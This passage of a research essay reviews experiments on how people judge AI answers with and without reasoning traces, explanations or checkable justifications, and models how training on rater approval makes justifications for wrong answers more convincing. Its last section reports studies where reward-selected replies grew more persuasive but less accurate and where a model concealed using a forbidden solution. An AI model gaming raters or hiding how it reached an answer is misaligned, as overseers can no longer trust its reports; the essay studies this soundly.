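Before seeing the AI's answer, participants in Palod and colleagues' study said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table gives the share of their judgements that were correct.

| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
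| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with the bare answer. For everyone else, the bare answer was the worst display, with accuracy slightly below chance. The one-sided explanation raised accuracy by about 14 points among people who might have solved the problem, but by less than 5 among those who couldn't. In that last group, false trust, the share of approvals that were mistaken, was nearly the same with the one-sided explanation (53.6%) as with the bare answer (54.3%).

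Palod and colleagues recommend showing people who are unsure of themselves the arguments for and against an answer. In the middle group, this display did have the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. Among people who couldn't solve the problem, the full trace did slightly better on both measures, with false trust of 43.9% against 45.9%. These gaps are small, and each display had only about 200 judgements across the three groups, so the order of the displays within a column isn't reliable.

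The sharper contrast is between people who knew the answer and people who didn't, which fits the book review results. But the procedure may explain part of it. People who said they knew the answer had to choose their own before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more critical of the AI's answer, whatever they knew. The others went straight to the AI's answer.

### How a rater judges reasoning without checking it

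A rater who can't check the reasoning has to judge the answer by something else, quite possibly by how good the reasoning seems. After each verdict, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the traces, although the one-sided explanations were written by a different model from the one that gave the answer.

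Participants approved the answer 86.7% of the time when they called its trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful. The paper's percentages imply that participants called the one-sided explanation helpful for 84 of 100 correct answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones, so these ratings were almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. They called the trace helpful for 62 of 100 correct answers and 51 of 100 wrong ones. The percentages also imply that participants approved about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 22% when they found it unhelpful.

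This may explain why the trace did better than the one-sided explanation. A post-hoc explanation supports the answer whether it is right or wrong, but a trace includes the model's hesitations and false starts, which might be somewhat more common when the answer is wrong. The gap between 62 and 51 could be due to chance, though, and participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

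Traces are also hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning about questions whose supporting facts were on the screen. R1's traces scored 3.46 out of 5 for being possible to follow without confusion, against 4.54 for summaries of them and 4.28 for post-hoc explanations. The traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, against 2.87 for the summaries and 2.92 for the explanations. Experienced users struggle too. Nine of them, surveyed by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) in *When the Chain Breaks*, complained that long traces lack a summary, that self-corrections make it hard to connect a conclusion to its premises, and that they had to search the web to find out whether a step was true. Raters who are paid by the item have little reason to make that effort.

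#### Length

In the clearest test of length, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a language model's response, and asked how likely the model's answer was to be correct. The questions were trivia or came from exams in subjects such as physics and history, and most participants had no special knowledge of them. One experiment, with 179 people, used responses of three lengths. The median length of the long version was between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and that of the short version was between 24 and 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

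Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer when the response gave short reasons than when it gave none, and more confident still when the reasons were long. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 for responses with long reasons and 0.57 for those with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference.

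In a separate experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default, and the AUC was about 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model. The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability they assigned to the answer, which participants did not see, gave an AUC of about 0.75. If impressions follow the bell curves that d′ assumes, these figures correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.3 for people and 0.95 for the models. So the models had information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the exam questions, where participants also gave their own answers, 82% of responses matched the model's. When participants' answers differed from the model's, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

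Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly and took their length as a sign of accuracy. They also suggest that RLHF, which passes on raters' preference for longer explanations, may be one reason models' explanations sound more confident than the models are.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long (2026)* reports that people judging language model responses were most accurate overall when the responses were medium-length, and that long responses brought no comparable gain over short ones. When the response was wrong, accuracy ranged from about 25% to 54%, depending on length. A length limit could therefore matter a good deal for wrong answers, but there is no reason to expect one limit to be best for every task. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the longest text, the full trace, didn't raise approval of wrong answers.

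#### Fluency and confident wording

Fluency is harder to isolate because fluent text usually differs from clumsy text in other ways. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators were worse at recognising errors in chatbot answers that were more plausible and fluent. This is a correlation across answers from different chatbots and prompts, so fluency may not be the cause. A plausible error may be hard to spot because it is close to the truth, however it is phrased.

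Confident wording is easier to test, since a researcher can change a few words and leave the argument alone. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The researchers planted an error in most of these explanations. They also varied the tone, hedging some with words such as "might" and "perhaps", wording some more neutrally, and adding phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" to others.

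Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages include the reasoning with no planted error, but the effect of confident wording is statistically significant after allowing for the type of error. Tone had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system. Confident wording made participants modestly less willing to report an error, but there is no evidence here that it made them approve more wrong answers.

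In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people rated answers that began "I am not sure" as much less likely to be correct than those that began "I am sure". The researchers set the wording, so it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. They then simulated wording that matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In this simulation, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. That limit matters less for raters, who only have to approve or reject.

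#### Agreement with one's own view

Moral questions are an extreme case of reasoning that raters can't check against anything, but most people have an opinion on them. Park and colleagues used such questions to study what happens when a reader already likes or dislikes the verdict. They took reasoning that two annotators had checked for errors, left some of it unchanged, and planted one of three errors in the rest. An omission removed a necessary step, a contradiction made one step conflict with another, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the image or the description. They then paired reasoning with a verdict that either matched or contradicted the label in MORALISE, the collection of scenarios they used. These labels record annotators' majority opinion, so a "correct" verdict here is one that matches that opinion.

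The participants' first task was to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table shows how often they said yes.

| Reasoning | Verdict matches the label | Verdict contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

People missed nearly half of the planted contradictions when the verdict was the conventional one, and fewer than a fifth when it wasn't. Park and colleagues found a weak correlation (−0.29) between agreeing with the verdict and missing errors, but this could also arise because people who spot an error then disagree with the verdict. The first result is better evidence that the verdict affects what people miss, because the researchers chose the verdict.

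In the row for clean reasoning, people who saw an unconventional verdict also reported far more errors, although the researchers had planted none. This casts doubt on the idea that people may read more closely when they dislike the conclusion. If those reports count as false alarms, the d′ for spotting contradictions is about 1.9 with a conventional verdict and 1.5 with an unconventional one. By that measure, people who saw a verdict they probably disliked were more willing to report an error but no better at finding one. However, reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict arguably has a fault somewhere, even if nobody planted it, in which case some of the 27% were right to report an error.

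Omissions were the hardest errors to notice. Averaged over both kinds of verdict, people reported an error in 39% of the chains with a missing step, against 69% for contradictions and 66% for hallucinations. In 27.5% of the chains with a missing step, people missed the error and also agreed with the verdict or trusted the system strongly, about twice the rate for the other two errors. To notice an omission, a reader has to think of a step that isn't on the page. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, some of the omitted steps may also have been too obvious to need stating, so readers who filled them in weren't necessarily careless.

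This is a problem for developers because models often leave out steps. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that omissions were the most common fault in every model, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. GPT-5.2 classified the faults, including those in its own reasoning, though human reviewers agreed with 92% of a sample of its judgements.

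The influence of agreement is particularly hard for developers to control because it doesn't depend on the model's writing, so length limits and neutral wording won't remove it. Some developers ask raters to mark errors in the reasoning as well as judge the answer, hoping the marks will serve as a second check. Park and colleagues' results suggest that raters who like an answer will tend to leave its reasoning unmarked, so the second check is weakest on the wrong answers that raters are most inclined to approve.

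## Raters who can check it, and what hiding it costs

Raters who can't check the reasoning fall back on its length, its tone or whether they like its conclusion. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this problem explains most of the disappointing results from experiments on explanations. In their view, an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. They think it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the AI reached that answer.

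### A route through a maze and a highlighted phrase

Their clearest example is a puzzle that asks whether any route leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. An AI system answers yes and draws a route. Someone who had only the "yes" would have to solve the maze, which can mean trying every dead end, or take the AI's word for it. With the drawn route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are also much easier to check than to solve. For example, colouring the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take an enormous amount of work, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

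In Fok and Weld's example, an AI is asked whether a film review is positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced its answer. The review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible, and the AI wrongly answers "positive". The highlighted praise looks like good support because it really is in the review, but a reader can't judge the whole review from it. Highlighting can work for other questions. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace settles it. The Belphin paragraph in Wen and colleagues' experiment was more like the film review, because its quotations were relevant but didn't settle the question.

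To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and mark whether each explanation allowed verification. In all five cases they marked as allowing it, people with the AI's help did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, there was no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and a confidence score. But Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves, knowing how the experiments had turned out, and "allows verification" is loose enough for that knowledge to influence the labels. For example, they marked the LSAT arguments from Bansal and colleagues' study as not allowing verification, but a later experiment found that a different kind of explanation helped people a good deal on LSAT questions.

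Older research on how groups solve problems also supports their theory. On a maths puzzle, a group often needs only one member with the right answer, because that member can show the others why it is right. Psychologists call such answers demonstrable. According to two of them, Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, for an answer to be demonstrable the group must share a language or set of rules and have enough information, and the members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution. The member who is right also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer. Several of these conditions depend on the audience and the setting, so one rater may be able to check a justification that another can't.

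#### What a failed argument proves

Even for a maze, checking a drawn route can confirm a "yes" but can't rule it out. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, "yes" is correct. If it crosses a wall, the rater knows only that this route fails, and another may work. A "no" needs a different kind of support, such as an unbroken line of wall between the entrance and the exit. Similarly, a valid proof establishes its conclusion, but an invalid proof doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

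Fok and Weld call this case "right for the wrong reason" and warn that people may reject a correct answer because its explanation is faulty. Raters could make this mistake often. Park and colleagues found that models often leave out steps, so a rater who rejected every answer with a gap in its reasoning would reject many correct ones. A broken argument is still some evidence against an answer if wrong answers come with broken arguments more often than correct answers do. But the rater should mostly treat a broken argument as missing support and judge the answer as if it had come without one. Rating instructions can make this easier by asking about the argument and the answer separately.

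Multiple-choice questions raise a related problem. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which one has the shortest route. Drawing a route to the AI's chosen exit shows that the exit is reachable but gives the reader no other route to compare it with. They conjecture that this explanation wouldn't help, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. The reader would still have to trust that each route was the shortest. They didn't test this, but the example suggests that a justification for one option can be entirely correct and still leave the rater unable to tell whether another option is better.

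### What checking costs the rater

A checkable justification is useful only if the rater checks it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat people as weighing the effort of engaging with a problem against the likely benefit. Someone can accept an AI's answer with no effort, or they can solve the problem themselves or check the explanation. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, it does not reduce overreliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that this was the case in much of the earlier research.

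They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people from Prolific. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also gave its route, which was sound when the exit was right and went through a wall when the exit was wrong. Overreliance, the same measure as F, was the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

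| Study | What it varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze, and whether the AI drew its route | 340 | Drawn routes lowered overreliance in the largest mazes (50×50 squares) but made no clear difference in smaller ones |
| 2 | Route drawn on the maze, or written out as "left, up, right…" | 340, half of them from study 1 | Overreliance was lower with drawn routes; written ones did no better than no route |
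| 3 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | The more obvious the mistake, the lower the overreliance |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | How much pay people would give up to get the AI's route | 76 | People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for drawn routes than written ones |

In the largest mazes, the estimated difference between having no route and having a drawn one was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is a difference in log odds, as seems likely from the paper's other estimates, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the route. Study 4 found the same effect in a new group of participants. The written directions contained the same information as the drawn route, but the reader had to trace them through the maze step by step.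 Most justifications that raters see are written text, and many may also take this kind of work to check.

Study 5 measured how much participants valued the explanations. They chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and one that also came with a route, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer over five choices to find where the two were about equally attractive. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium-sized mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

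Vasconcelos and colleagues state their model in words, but a simple version shows how it applies to raters. Suppose a correct verdict is worth $b$ to the rater, a share $q$ of the AI's answers is correct, and checking takes effort worth $e$ and always gives the right verdict. A rater who accepts everything is wrong on a share $1-q$ of the items, so checking is worth the trouble only if

$$b(1-q) > e.$$

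If the AI is wrong one time in five, a 50-cent bonus makes checking worth 10 cents per maze, and a 1-cent bonus makes it worth a fifth of a cent. Participants' basic pay was 20 cents a minute, so the larger bonus pays for about 30 seconds of checking and the smaller one for about half a second. If the AI were wrong only one time in fifty, even the 50-cent bonus would pay for just 3 seconds. Raters therefore have less reason to check as the model gets better, even when each error they miss does as much damage as before. People don't make this calculation explicitly, and Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, but the bonus affected behaviour in the direction this calculation implies.

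#### How far the maze results carry over

Every wrong exit in these studies came with a route that visibly broke the rules, so anyone who followed the line would find the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their explanations "perfect" and acknowledge that real AI systems don't produce them. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no single step that a careful reader would recognise as invalid.

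In one version of study 3, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. This result needs the same caution, because only 15 people saw this version and a system that can colour the illegal part of its route must already be able to detect the violation. A developer could use that ability to reject the answer without asking a rater.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried the idea on text. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early. They think five paragraphs were hardly more work than one, because many participants wrote that they had skimmed or searched for key words. They may be right, but the evidence for the cost-benefit model still comes from mazes.

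### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations on two different tasks. One was RAVEN puzzles, in which a person picks the panel that completes a pattern in a grid of abstract shapes. The other was LSAT logic questions, the type Bansal and colleagues had used. The participants were university students in science and engineering who earned money for each correct answer.

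In the first puzzle experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the answer from DCNet, a specialised program. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further after the explanation (48.8%). Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 alone and 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

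The results were similar in cases where a student had at first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The sample was small, and the researchers hadn't calculated in advance how large it needed to be, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

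In the second puzzle experiment, 100 students worked in five groups of 20. One group worked alone and got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with written reasoning, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI gave to each option. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no statistically significant differences among them. Cohen and colleagues arranged for the AI to be right on six of each student's ten puzzles. Recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a student replaced with the correct one, was 16.2% with written reasoning and 37.5% with probabilities. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.055$). Because the answers came from different models, the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group.

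The highest score, 69.5%, came from a rule that the researchers applied afterwards to the probability group's responses. The rule used the AI's answer when its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and kept the student's answer otherwise. No group of students worked this way, so the figure is only a benchmark.

The LSAT results were very different. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

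| Display | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanation helped students accept correct answers and correct wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. This is the best result for written explanations in any of the experiments so far, so its reliability matters to developers.

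The gain in agreement with correct answers, 26.7 points, is large. The gain in recovery is harder to interpret for rating, because students who rejected the AI's wrong answer but picked another wrong option didn't count as recovered, though a rater who did the same would have given the correct verdict. F could therefore have been anywhere up to 72.5% with the AI's answer alone, and anywhere up to 52.5% with the explanation. It probably fell, but perhaps by much less than 20 points. All the evidence on wrong answers also comes from the same four questions, and the paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a mistake.

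#### Why the tasks differ

Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation has to match the form of the problem. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a written explanation can point to the step that fails. A RAVEN puzzle is a set of pictures, so the reader has to turn sentences about shapes back into shapes. Vasconcelos and colleagues' written directions put a similar burden on the reader and didn't help either. The puzzle explanations may also have been poor, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes miscounted the shapes and the researchers then had to give it the correct numbers in the prompt.

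The prompts also differed in a way that may matter more. For the puzzles, the researchers asked for three or four lines of logic behind the model's best choice, while for the LSAT they asked for one or two sentences on each of the four options. The LSAT format is close to Fok and Weld's maze with routes to all three exits. Students could compare the reasons each option did or didn't fit, and when the AI had chosen badly, they might notice from the sentences on the correct option. The brief expert explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' study, helped the students much less.

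If this reading is right, the LSAT result supports explaining all the options but is weak evidence about attaching an argument for one answer. The experiment can't confirm this reading, because the two tasks also differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and the students. Cohen and colleagues say they can't isolate any one cause.

### Something to check against

Some raters don't need a justification because they can work out the answer themselves. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, gave 19 undergraduates competition-style maths problems with a model's answer, with or without its justification. The students had first passed a test of maths and reading. They judged 83.6% of the bare answers correctly and 80.9% of the answers with justifications. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the gap could easily be chance, but a large benefit from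 the justifications is unlikely. Palod and colleagues' participants who already knew the answer also did best without any reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the same items to language models acting as raters. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they judged 55.0% of the bare answers correctly, and justifications raised this to 84.8%. When they could reason first, justifications raised their accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8%. Justifications helped most when the raters would otherwise have been guessing, whereas the undergraduates, like people solving an easy maze, had little to gain.

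Human raters who can't work out the answer can instead look at the evidence directly. *To Believe or Not To Believe*, a 2026 study, compared ways of helping people check AI answers against documents. People worked faster with model-written explanations than with the document alone, but they relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. Passages that a simple search tool pulled from the document also saved time and were a better compromise for simple checks. For more complex checks, the study found that sending people to the full document might make them more accurate.

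Explanations do less harm when raters can also see the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't increase overreliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Participants who said they relied less on the AI also used the evidence more. Kim and colleagues' clickable sources also made people less likely to approve wrong answers. Without evidence, a rater can only look for inconsistencies within the argument.

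### Why more evidence shouldn't hurt, and when it does

Several of these experiments suggest hiding the reasoning from raters who can't check it, but a well-known theorem seems to imply that a rater who sees the justification can do no worse than one who doesn't. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who follows the standard rules of rational choice never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding, because they can always look at it and then do what they would have done anyway. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931.

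The theorem, however, has conditions, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the formal ones. One is that the person's choice must not affect how likely the possible facts are. A single rating meets this condition, since approving an answer doesn't make it correct. But the evidence also has to be free, and reading a long justification takes a rater time. Most importantly, the person has to give the evidence the right weight, which requires knowing how often wrong answers come with convincing support.

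#### A worked case

Suppose half the answers are correct. The model's justification convinces the rater for 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The loss is 7 units for approving a wrong answer and 3 for rejecting a correct one.

If the rater thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, approving it has an expected cost of $7(1-p)$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $3p$. Approval is the better choice only if $p$ is above 70%. A bare answer has a probability of 50%, so the rater should reject them all, which costs $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ per answer. When the justification is convincing, the probability rises to

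$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%,$$

which is still below 70%. The rater who weighs the evidence correctly therefore rejects everything with or without the justification, and loses 1.5 either way. The justification does no harm, as the theorem promises.

Now take a rater who believes that only 10% of wrong answers get a convincing justification. This rater puts the probability after a convincing justification at $0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90\%$ and approves. The actual cost per answer is

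$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 2.25.$$

The first term is the loss from approving wrong answers, and the second is the loss from rejecting the few correct answers with unconvincing justifications. The rater expects to lose only 0.5 per answer and can't tell without feedback that this estimate is too low. With the justifications hidden, the same rater would reject everything and lose 1.5 per answer, so hiding them helps.

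A smaller error would do the same harm, because any rater who believes that fewer than about 39% of wrong answers get convincing support will approve and lose 2.25. The true rate of 60% is also plausible, since Palod and colleagues' participants found one-sided explanations helpful for about as many wrong answers as correct ones.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this calculation in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. They prove that, for a common family of loss functions, the benefit a person gets from an AI's input equals the value of the new information it contains minus a penalty for misusing it. In the worked case, the penalty is 0.75 and the information has no value, because it never changes what a well-informed rater does.

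Amin and colleagues also analyse the mistake of treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own when both come from the same source. Suppose a rater starts from even odds, reads the Belphin story and becomes 65% sure of the wrong answer. The model then argues for the same answer from the same passage. If the rater counts this as fresh evidence, their confidence rises to about 78%, which crosses the 70% line. Amin and colleagues find that when the overlap is small, people who make this mistake still gain from the AI's input. When it is moderate, weak AI systems make them worse off and strong ones help. When it is very high, they would do better without the AI.

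#### How much the argument for hiding proves

Raters who misjudge justifications aren't always better off without them. According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), earlier work showed that, for a broad range of imperfect ways of updating beliefs, having some information is never worse than having none. A rater who is too sceptical, believing that 80% of wrong answers get convincing justifications, rejects everything and loses 1.5, the same as with bare answers. Hiding justifications helps here only when the rater overrates what a convincing one shows.

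The misinformed rater's mistake also has to change the verdict to do harm. If a rater loses 3 units for either kind of error, the rater should approve any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. The well-informed and misinformed raters then both approve the answers with convincing justifications and lose 1.05 units per answer. A rater who rejected every bare answer would still lose 1.5, so here the justification helps the misinformed rater too.

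Finally, the worked case assumes that raters reject bare answers, but Kim and colleagues' participants approved most of them. A rater who approved every bare answer in the worked case would lose 3.5. Showing the justification would reduce that loss to 2.25, even if the rater badly overrated it. So a developer who wants to hide the reasoning needs evidence of how raters treat bare answers, as well as evidence that they misread the reasoning.

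An alternative to hiding justifications is to correct raters' beliefs about how often wrong answers are convincingly justified. A rater who knows that 60% of wrong answers come with convincing support does no worse than one who sees no justifications, and can still benefit from those that are better than average. Whether raters would act on such a figure is an open question.

The result is quite different for raters who can check the justification. Suppose checking exposes almost every bad argument, so the justification is convincing for only 5% of wrong answers but still for 90% of correct ones. A convincing justification now makes the answer about 95% likely to be correct. Both the well-informed and the misinformed rater approve it, and the average loss per answer falls to 0.325, compared with 1.5 when the reasoning is hidden. In this calculation, checking lowers the share of wrong answers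 that get past the rater. The misinformed rater's belief, which was very harmful when 60% of wrong answers had convincing justifications, therefore does no harm here.

### Answers that a rater can't judge bare

Some tasks ask for the reasoning itself, such as proving a theorem, finding and explaining a bug in a program, or interpreting a contract clause. Without its reasoning, an answer to a request for a proof would say only that the theorem is true, which the question already implied. Raters could approve every such answer and nearly always be right, because people seldom ask for a proof of something false, but the developer wouldn't learn from those approvals whether the model can prove anything. If a rater can't follow a proof, hiding it doesn't help, and the developer needs a rater who can follow it or a proof-checking program.

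Advice is less clear-cut. A recommendation to put off an operation may be sound for a patient with mild symptoms and dangerous for one with a hidden risk, and the reasons show the rater which patient the recommendation assumes. A rater who sees only the recommendation can do little more than compare it with what they would have said, so approval mostly measures agreement. Showing the reasons doesn't make the advice provable. Research on groups distinguishes problems with a demonstrable answer from matters of judgement, where a group can agree but nobody can prove the point. A rater can still check the factual parts of the advice, such as a dosage, a deadline or an assumption about the person's circumstances, even if how to weigh the considerations remains a matter of opinion.

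Surprising but correct answers do have a fact to check, and they are the correct answers that raters are most likely to reject when they see no justification. Suppose an answer looks only 20% likely to be right at first sight and, as in the worked case, the rater should approve only above 70%. If the justification is persuasive but can't be checked, and such justifications convince the rater for 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the probability rises to about 27% and the rater should still reject the answer. If the rater can check the justification, and such justifications convince for 90% of correct answers but only 5% of wrong ones, the probability rises to about 82% and the rater should approve.

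A rater who sees only the answer tends to approve whatever fits what they already believe, so the correct answers they reject will include counterintuitive facts, unconventional moves in a game, and results that contradict their training. They will also reject some correct answers in an unfamiliar form, such as an algebraic expression that equals the expected one but looks different. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations led people to accept some surprising correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. On Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions, students who saw only the AI's answer rejected 37.5% of the correct ones, while students who also saw an explanation of each option rejected 10.8%.

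## Allowing for a model trained on the raters' approval

The experiments so far used justifications that had not been optimised for raters' approval. RLHF does optimise for that approval, so comparing two displays before training measures how raters respond to justifications that training will replace.

### How selection wears out a convincing argument

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, a simple substitute for RLHF. The model writes several candidate outputs, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Full RLHF also favors high-scoring outputs, but it does so by changing the model itself.

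Take the worked case from the previous section, in which half the answers are correct and a justification convinces the rater for 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose the answer to each question stays fixed and only the justification varies. If the model writes $n$ justifications, and each has an independent probability $p$ of convincing the rater, the probability that at least one of them does is

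$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table compares this rater, who can't check the justifications, with one who can check them and finds only 5% of those for wrong answers convincing.

| Justifications to choose from | Cannot check: wrong answers that convince | Cannot check: convincing answers that are correct | Can check: wrong answers that convince | Can check: convincing answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
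| 1 | 60% | 60% | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 97% | 51% | 19% | 84% |
| 16 | 100% | 50% | 56% | 64% |
| 64 | 100% | 50% | 96% | 51% |

When there are four justifications to choose from, nearly every wrong answer has one that convinces a rater who can't check it, so a convincing justification raises the probability that the answer is correct only from 50% to 51%. The rater's judgement hasn't changed, but whatever they had learned about how often wrong answers come with good support is now out of date. Checking delays this effect but doesn't prevent it. Assuming independent draws exaggerates how fast it happens, since justifications for the same answer tend to resemble each other. But RLHF also does more than pick among samples, because it can lead the model to write kinds of argument that it seldom wrote before.

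The table leaves out the benefit of selection. If the model's candidates include both right and wrong answers, selection favours the right ones because they convince raters more often. For example, if each candidate has a 50% chance of being correct and the system keeps the first convincing one, 60% of the kept answers are correct with the rater who can't check, and 95% with the rater who can. So training on approval makes a model more accurate on questions it can sometimes answer, but on questions it always gets wrong, it can only make the arguments more convincing.

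Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection with real people. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion on a British political issue, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn of a conversation, and sent the one with the highest prediction. For the open Llama models, this increased people's agreement with the model's position by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of the model's claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points.

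Both effects are small, but the researchers had not asked for inaccurate replies. The selected replies contained about one more factual claim per conversation, and the false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers explicitly told a Llama model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. Selection had less effect on commercial models, raising persuasion by 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies differed less from one another.

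Selection can also favour justifications that conceal how the model reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a small Llama model maths problems with the solution included in the prompt, and told it not to use the solution. The reward model saw only the prompt and the finished response. Choosing the response it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy was about 15 points lower when the researchers replaced the solution with one to a different problem, which shows that the Llama model was using it. Like other unfaithful reasoning, this mainly harms raters who read the working to see how the model reached its answer.

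### Wen and colleagues' experiment

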